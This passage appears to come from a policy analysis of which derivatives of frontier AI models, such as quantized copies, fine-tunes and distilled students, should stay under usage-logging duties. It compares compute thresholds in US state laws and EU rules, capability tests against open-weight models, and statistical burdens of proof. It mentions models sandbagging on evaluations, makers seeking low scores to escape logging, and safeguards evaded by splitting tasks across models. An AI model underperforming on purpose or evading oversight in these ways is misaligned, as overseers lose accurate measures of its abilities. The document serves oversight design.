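The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million. The student in the example cost $6 million, so the act would have covered it despite its low compute.

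But a useful student can cost far less than $5 million. If the 800,000 examples behind DeepSeek's R1 students averaged 5,000 tokens each, training the 32-billion-weight student on them once would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $1,200 of computing at the prices assumed here. Generating the examples would add to this, but the total would still be far below $5 million. The student was cheap because it started from a model whose training someone else had already paid for. A price limit would therefore exempt the kind of student that kept 87% to 97% of its teacher's scores.

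New York's 2026 amendment closely follows California's act in its duties on internal use. If it also uses California's definition of a frontier model, it removes the distillation clause, and the $6 million student falls outside New York's rules for the same reason it falls outside SB 53. The obvious reason for such a change would be to give developers the same definitions in both states.

### The three derivatives compared

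In the table, "covered" means the law's safety duties would apply to the derivative. The table assumes the parent meets each law's definition and the developer is large enough to have the duties.

| Rule | 4-bit copy | Fine-tuned version (10^24 FLOP) | Student (4 × 10^24 FLOP, $6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered as a derivative | Not on the list of derivatives, because the fine-tuning cost under $10 million | Probably not covered, because it is not a copy |
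| SB 53 | Covered on the natural reading | Covered, at 5.01 × 10^26 | Not covered, at 4 × 10^24 |
| EU, changes by the provider | Same model as the parent | Same model as the parent | Unclear; below the systemic-risk presumption if it is a separate model |
| EU, changes by an outsider | Outsider does not become a provider | Outsider does not become a provider, at 0.2% of the original compute | At 0.8%, below one third if distillation counts as a modification; otherwise a separate model |
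| RAISE Act, 2025 distillation clause | Clause does not apply | Clause does not apply | Covered, because it cost over $5 million |

None of the compute thresholds clearly covers a distilled model. New York's clause covered one only by combining a cost threshold with a requirement that the model be distilled from a frontier model.

The 4-bit copy is covered wherever the law applies the parent's history to its derivatives, largely regardless of compute. A rule that counted only new compute would exempt the copy first, although quantized copies usually keep more of the parent's ability than small distilled models do. The cheapest change may leave the model closest to its parent, so a logging rule can't use the cost of a change to decide which derivatives count.

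### The case for compute

Compute is useful earlier, when a developer has to decide which newly trained models need a log. The European Commission chose it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how that number corresponds to a model's performance and risk.

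Training compute can also be estimated before the model exists. Companies have to reserve processors well in advance of a large training run, so the Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, even if training isn't finished. A logging duty could likewise apply from the model's first checkpoint, without waiting for test results.

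Compute is fairly hard to dispute too, because a company can calculate it in two independent ways. One starts from the numbers of weights and training tokens. The other uses the hardware:

Training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the most operations each could perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieved. NVIDIA's H100 processor can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, 4,000 H100s would train the student in about 23 days. An auditor could check that figure against electricity use, cloud invoices or the company's job schedule without seeing the weights.

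The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Companies can also disagree about what to include, such as the compute used for a teacher model. Compute is therefore less definite than a hash, but much quicker to establish than capability.

Costs in dollars are less dependable because computing has become cheaper over time, while SB 1047 would have raised its dollar limits with inflation. If computing became four and a half times cheaper than in the example, even fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost no more than $10 million, and the bill's list of derivatives would contain no fine-tuned models.

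A developer could require a register entry before any large training job starts, which would put the $6 million student on the register weeks before it was finished. But the R1-style student would need only about 430 processor-hours, a little over two days on eight processors, and would look like any other small experiment. The researcher's 4-bit copy would not trigger the requirement, because making it involves no training job.

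### The distillation loophole

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes a "distillation loophole", in which a developer can put most of the compute into a teacher model and then distil a student whose own training falls below the threshold. The paper proposes seven accounting principles meant to reduce gaming, avoid penalising companies for work that reduces risk, and give consistent results across companies and jurisdictions. The Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train a teacher, so the loophole remains open in the EU.

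Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close this gap. The student's total would rise from 4 × 10^24 to 5.04 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold discussed here. But the tiny student that only sorts customers' emails would also have at least 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because it has the same teacher. Once the teacher's compute counts in full, the total mainly indicates whether a model has a covered teacher, so the compute rule becomes an inheritance rule and would need the same exemption for weak students.

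Pistillo and Villalobos reach that rule more directly, with one remedy that regulates every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. They also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold, never releases and uses only to produce smaller models for sale. The remedy covers those smaller models too, but it depends on regulators checking for models that companies use only internally. A duty to log internal use depends on the same checks.

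Their alternative is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the same factor that distillation reduces training compute, which they estimate at up to ten. With a tenfold reduction, the American threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 and the European one from 10^25 to 10^24. The student model in the example would then exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

The evidence for a factor of ten is thin. In one set of experiments Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. At the other extreme, MiniMA used a fiftieth of the compute of the model it was distilled from. With a factor of 50, the American threshold would be 2 × 10^24 and the student would be over it. Several of their other examples compare the student's size with its teacher's, which doesn't show that the two were equally capable. They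 acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings.

### Fine-tuning, expansion and heavier use

Pistillo and Villalobos also address models that start below the threshold. They wrote mainly about US Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations without explaining whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but whether fine-tuning counts matters for any threshold.

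They recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. The figure comes from research on how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as training compute grows. They treat a 2% improvement as the smallest they can reliably distinguish from chance. The extra compute needed for it is

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

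or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so this would spare regulators from tracking the tens of thousands of modified models that people publish.

The 15% rule is looser than SB 53. If a developer fine-tuned a model of 9 × 10^25 FLOP with another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 13%, SB 53 would count the total of 1.02 × 10^26 and cover the model, but the 15% rule would not. The rule still prevents a developer from avoiding coverage by splitting up the fine-tuning. If the daily fine-tuning in Kwon and Casper's example used 1% of the original compute each day, the total would pass 15% on the sixteenth day.

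A 2% improvement in average loss is the wrong test for deciding which derivatives need usage logs. A short round of fine-tuning on hacking problems could make a model much more useful to an insider while barely changing its loss on general text. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a training method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of its original training compute.

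Their paper examines two other ways to get more capability from less training. One is to build a larger model around a smaller model's weights, which they estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. They would lower the threshold to match. SB 53 probably already counts the smaller model's training, because expanding that model is a material modification, but the law doesn't adjust for the compute saved.

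The other way is to use more compute each time the model answers, for example by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. By that estimate, the student in the example could perform like a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The ratio varies between tasks, and they expect the expense to discourage companies from serving customers this way. It would discourage an insider less, because the company pays for the processors. A usage log that records computing time would reflect this use, but a count of training compute can't.

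*Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues more broadly that pre-training compute has become a steadily worse guide to what a model can do. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide. It still drives much of a model's ability, but developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and further training in reasoning.

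### A presumption the developer can rebut

A compute threshold does less harm if it only creates a presumption, as in the EU. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the duties for systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. An exempt provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and may then lose the exemption. Providers can't win an exemption by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present.

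Much of this would work for derivatives. A logging rule could use compute to select parent models, presume that all their quantized, fine-tuned and distilled derivatives are covered, and let the developer present evidence that a particular derivative is too weak to matter. Logging would continue in the meantime. Refusing dangerous requests would not exempt a derivative, since further training can remove the refusals. An exemption would lapse if someone trained the model again, as under an inheritance rule.

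The developer could not rebut the presumption by citing the derivative's own compute, because a capable copy normally takes little compute to make. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training methods, expected tools and maximum input length. It has left the choice of tests and other assessment methods to later legislation.

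## How to test whether a derivative is capable enough to count

A developer that logs every derivative until someone shows that it is weak has to define "weak" and decide how much evidence is enough. The developer can compare the derivative with its parent, with a fixed level of danger, or with the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without leaving a record.

### Parent, danger threshold or open-weight model

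A rule might keep a derivative covered if it scores at least 90% as high as its parent. The developer has both models and can give them the same test. But the percentage doesn't show how useful the derivative would be to an insider. The rule could exempt a derivative with 85% of a very strong parent's score, even if it is better than anything outside the company, and cover one with 95% of an old parent's score that is worse than a model anyone can download for free.

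A danger threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the parent. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, gives examples for hacking and AI research. A model meets the hacking threshold if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It meets the AI research threshold if it can complete eight-hour machine-learning projects with the same reliability, or if it can more than double the speed of human researchers. But like OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, a fixed threshold would eventually cover models that give insiders no special advantage.

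Comparing the derivative with the best open-weight model measures that advantage directly. A publicly available closed model is a less suitable baseline because the company running it can log and restrict its use.

The three rules can lead to different results. For example, the parent might score 80 on a test of a dangerous ability, where the danger threshold is 60 and the best open-weight model scores 65.

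| Derivative | Score | At least 90% of the parent's score | Danger threshold of 60 | Better than the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 78 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large student | 68 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Medium student | 62 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Tiny student | 20 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The large student is the clearest argument against relying on the parent's score. Under that test, nobody would have to log insiders' use of the student, even though it is better than any model they could download. If a new open-weight model later scored 79, the open-weight rule would exempt the 4-bit copy, but the other two rules would still cover it.

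If a duty is meant to prevent exclusive use, the best test for exempting a derivative is to compare it with open-weight models. The parent's score is still useful for screening. If the parent is far ahead of the open-weight models and the derivative performs almost as well as the parent, the derivative doesn't need a longer test.

### How existing exemptions use the comparison

The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar exemption. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* exempts a model from the commitment on security if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. In such comparisons, "model" means a single version, so the developer would have to assess the researcher's 4-bit copy separately from its parent.

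The exemption applies to security measures, not usage logs. Those measures include a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, so a developer that wrongly exempted a derivative might lose track of where its copies are.

METR's template has a similar exemption, but words it in two ways. The summary requires security measures for models that are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Read literally, this could include almost any model, because a model only has to match one weak open-weight model. The section on security instead applies if the developer has any model that can "match or exceed the capabilities of all open-weight models". METR kept "at least one" in the summary when it revised the template in November 2025. A logging rule should specify the best open-weight model as the benchmark.

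The test should also compare each ability separately. Suppose a derivative scores 75 in hacking and 50 in persuasion, and the best open-weight model scores 65 and 60. The derivative isn't inferior overall, but it falls short of the open-weight model in persuasion, so the two wordings could lead to different results. Its lead in hacking should be enough to keep it covered by logging duties.

The Code's separate test for "similarly safe or safer" models compares a new model with a "safe reference model", usually one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the model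 passes, the developer can skip some outside testing and reporting.

An ordinary 4-bit copy could easily pass the test if its parent were the reference model. That would be a poor reason to stop logging the copy, because the developer may have relied partly on logging when it judged the parent acceptably safe. The test would suit a logging rule only if the reference were a model that already needs no log, such as an open-weight one.

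### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag determines roughly how long a strong derivative would remain covered. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

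The lower figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes mainly from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

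More recent results don't show open-weight models' lag behind frontier models continuing to shrink. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking as of 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With that average gap, a derivative of a frontier model would have to lose more than 8 points to fall below the best open-weight model. The table adds an earlier estimate from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on outside data.

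| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | General | 4–8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These estimates use different tests, so the rows don't form a trend. They also count from a closed model's release, when its developer's staff may already have been using it. If staff had a model for six weeks before release and open-weight models caught up six and a half months after release, staff would have had an advantage for about eight months.

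The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The post describes its data as imperfect and warns that poor hosting of open-weight models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. A developer should still use some private tests, or it may release derivatives that are better than any open-weight model.

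An average lag also can't determine whether a particular derivative is covered. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). A derivative of one of those leading models could lose a lot of skill and still be ahead of Kimi K3.

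### Which abilities to test

For a duty meant to prevent a secret seizure of power, the tests should cover at least hacking, strategic planning, persuasion and AI research. Forethought includes the first two among the abilities useful for seizing a state. Persuasion could help win over officials or the public, and a model skilled in AI research could help build a secret loyalty into its successors. The Code lists all four as capabilities that may create systemic risk. The European Commission also includes concentration of power among the examples that signatories must consider when identifying risks.

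Good tests exist for some of these abilities but not all:

| Ability | Tests available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cybench and CVE-Bench, both in METR's template; AISI's simulated networks | AISI's networks have no active defenders |
| AI research | RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench | Scores may not show how much a model helps with the company's own code |
| Persuasion | Experiments on whether AI-written arguments and propaganda persuade people | METR's template leaves the danger threshold for developers to define |
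| Strategic planning | A test of devising strategies to get around safety controls; long tasks such as AISI's simulated attack | Little that tests political or organisational planning |

METR warns that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into an ability to cause real-world harm. Delaney and colleagues also recommend asking experts how useful a model would be for dangerous tasks. Expert judgement would matter most for planning, where the tests are weakest.

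A general test can miss a specialised distilled model, just as it can miss a model fine-tuned on hacking problems. A small model distilled only from a covered model's outputs on security might get a low average score on a test that includes law, medicine and history, even if it matched the covered model in security.

Performance can be uneven within one field too. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5. In the long simulated attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model. A derivative could instead do better on long attacks than on short tasks. The developer should therefore test derivatives on both short and long tasks, and keep logging any derivative that is strong enough in at least one of the listed abilities.

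### Who has to prove what

Suppose a parent solves 80% of 500 independent tasks and its derivative solves 76%. The gap is 4 points, but another 500 tasks would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.026

or 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about −1 to 9 points.

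If releasing a derivative from the logging duties requires proof that it is more than 10 points worse than its parent, the whole interval for the gap between them must lie above 10. This derivative stays covered because the test hasn't shown that it is worse at all.

The burden of proof matters more for a derivative that scores 69%. The table compares a rule under which logging continues unless the gap is proven to be above 10 points with one under which logging stops unless the gap is proven to be below 10 points.

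| Derivative's score | Gap | 95% interval | Proof needed to stop logging | Proof needed to continue logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 4 points | −1 to 9 | Covered | Covered |
| 69% | 11 points | 6 to 16 | Covered | Released |
| 64% | 16 points | 10.5 to 21.5 | Released | Released |

The better rule is to require logging until the maker proves that the derivative is not capable enough to count, because a missing record does more harm than an unnecessary one. Doubtful models should count as derivatives for the same reason. The rule also gives the maker a reason to run a large test, since a small one would leave too much doubt to end the logging duty.

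The same calculation works with an open-weight model in place of the parent, but the developer then only has to show that the derivative is worse to release it from the logging duties. If the open-weight model scored 70% and the derivative 62% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the interval for the difference would be about 2 to 14 points, so the developer could release the derivative from the duties. If the derivative scored 66%, it would stay covered because the interval would be about −2 to 10 points, which includes zero.

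500 independent tasks are hard to find. With 70 tasks, the number AISI used, the interval around the original 4-point gap would run from about −10 to 18 points. The derivative would have to score about 55% for the test to establish a gap above 10 points. Related tasks also provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 500 tasks came in 50 groups of ten, and each model always passed or failed a whole group, they would provide only as much evidence as 50 tasks.

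Giving both models the same tasks can make the estimate of the gap between them more precise. Suppose the parent alone solves 40 of the 500 tasks, the derivative alone solves 20, and both solve or both fail the rest. The gap is still 4 percentage points, but a calculation that uses these matched results gives an interval of about 1 to 7 points. This would show that the derivative is slightly weaker, but not by enough to exempt it from the logging duties.

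Testing four abilities also makes release harder. If a truly weak derivative has a 90% chance of passing each test for release, and the results are independent, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. The developer can either accept some extra logging or use more tasks.

The Code's definition of a valid test mentions sample size, statistical significance and repeated runs, but sets no minimum for any of them. A logging rule would need to set its own minimums before testing starts.

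### When the maker wants a low score

Someone applying to exempt a derivative from logging wants it to score poorly, whereas companies usually want their models to score well. The applicant may therefore put little effort into the test, even without meaning to deceive anyone. A model without suitable tools or enough time can fail tasks it would otherwise complete. A model may also refuse dangerous tasks that a helpful-only version would attempt.

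Some models may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging during a 24-hour review before using it internally.

An independent tester, whose pay and career don't depend on the result, has less reason to want a low score. The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. But the developer can skip outside evaluation if it classifies the model as similarly safe or safer. A logging rule shouldn't copy this exemption, because an outsider needs to check the developer's claim that a model is harmless.

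Outsiders already test major models. Delaney and colleagues report that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, and that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together. These tests show that outsiders can test individual models, but not that they could test thousands of routine internal copies. They wouldn't have to if the duty applied by default, because only derivatives proposed for exemption would need a test.

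The computing cost would be modest. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 for Opus 4.5, so ten attempts would cost about $850. Staff time is a bigger constraint. The European Commission's Code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Elicitation is the testers' term for bringing out a model's best performance. The Code requires elicitation to match what a person misusing the model could achieve. For a logging duty, the relevant person is someone at the developer, who may have its best tools, plenty of computing power and the ability to fine-tune models. METR's template recommends fine-tuning the model to use tools, trying different software around it, and letting it run until its performance levels off or the cost reaches what a skilled human would charge for the task.

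The template also allows less testing effort for models that are substantially behind the frontier in measured capability or training compute. This is risky for derivatives because a low score from a weak test could be used to justify another weak test, and because a derivative may have used very little compute of its own. NVIDIA repaired a 4-bit copy and recovered nearly all of its lost mathematics score, which shows how much a test of the unrepaired copy could miss.

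Some evidence suggests that comparisons between models hold up when testers allow more running time. AISI first gave models five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then used a larger set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens each, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. This supports comparing a derivative with another model, not only with a fixed threshold, since extra time may raise both scores. The same team should test both models with equal effort. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. If testers underestimated the comparison model in this way when deciding whether to release a derivative from the logging duties, the derivative would look relatively stronger and stay covered unnecessarily.

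Testers should also report every attempt. A derivative exactly at the limit for release has about a 2.5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its maker repeated the test 20 times with new tasks and submitted only the best result, the chance would rise to about 40%.

A release should apply only to the weights, tools and running time the testers used. Under the Code, further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can require an updated report if they materially change what the model can do. The Code also requires lighter tests at points the developer defines in advance. METR's template suggests testing after each round of further training, before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and whenever effective compute doubles.

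Waiting for compute to double before retesting a derivative would be far too late, since fine-tuning uses so little. As under an inheritance rule, any further training should end the derivative's release from logging, but here only until someone retests it. New tools or a much larger inference budget should do the same. The Code also requires an updated report every six months for the most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. A logging rule could use the same interval to catch improvements in prompts and test methods.

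These rules and recommendations are not evidence that retesting catches dangerous derivatives in time. Getting that evidence would require comparing the results of repeated tests on internal models with what staff were able to do with those models between tests.

A developer should also be able to apply again for release when a new open-weight model comes out, because the derivative may no longer give insiders an advantage, even if it has not changed.

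### Many weak copies

Several copies of a weak model can sometimes do the work of a stronger one. If a derivative has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 22 attempts. Repeated attempts are most useful when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that either works or doesn't.

But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A 10% average could also mean that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, in which case more copies wouldn't help. A test should therefore record how often the derivative solves each task over many attempts, as well as its average across all tasks.

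In AISI's simulated attack, a full attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at the developer's advertised price, so the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5 would cover about 71. But V4-Pro's average result over ten attempts was below Sonnet 4.5's. AISI couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked a hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Running more copies of a model might help with the plan if someone divided the work between them, but it wouldn't supply a skill that none of them had.

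For some work, the number of copies matters more than the ability of each one. A thousand copies of a moderately persuasive model can talk to a thousand people at once, but even the most persuasive model can't do this if an insider can run only one copy.

There is little direct evidence on combinations of models. METR's template, citing *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, notes that people can get around safeguards by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and giving them to different models. This supports considering combinations, but doesn't establish how many copies of a derivative would equal its parent. The Code lists parallel use and interactions between models as possible sources of risk, but it compares single model versions.

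A test for exempting a derivative from logging duties could give it and the best open-weight model the same total computing budget and let each run as many copies as that budget allows. The budget should reflect what an insider at the company could obtain. If the derivative did better, it would stay covered, even if one copy was weaker than the open-weight model. For exempt derivatives, the developer could still keep light records of who ran them and how many copies they used, so that an auditor would notice if someone started running thousands.
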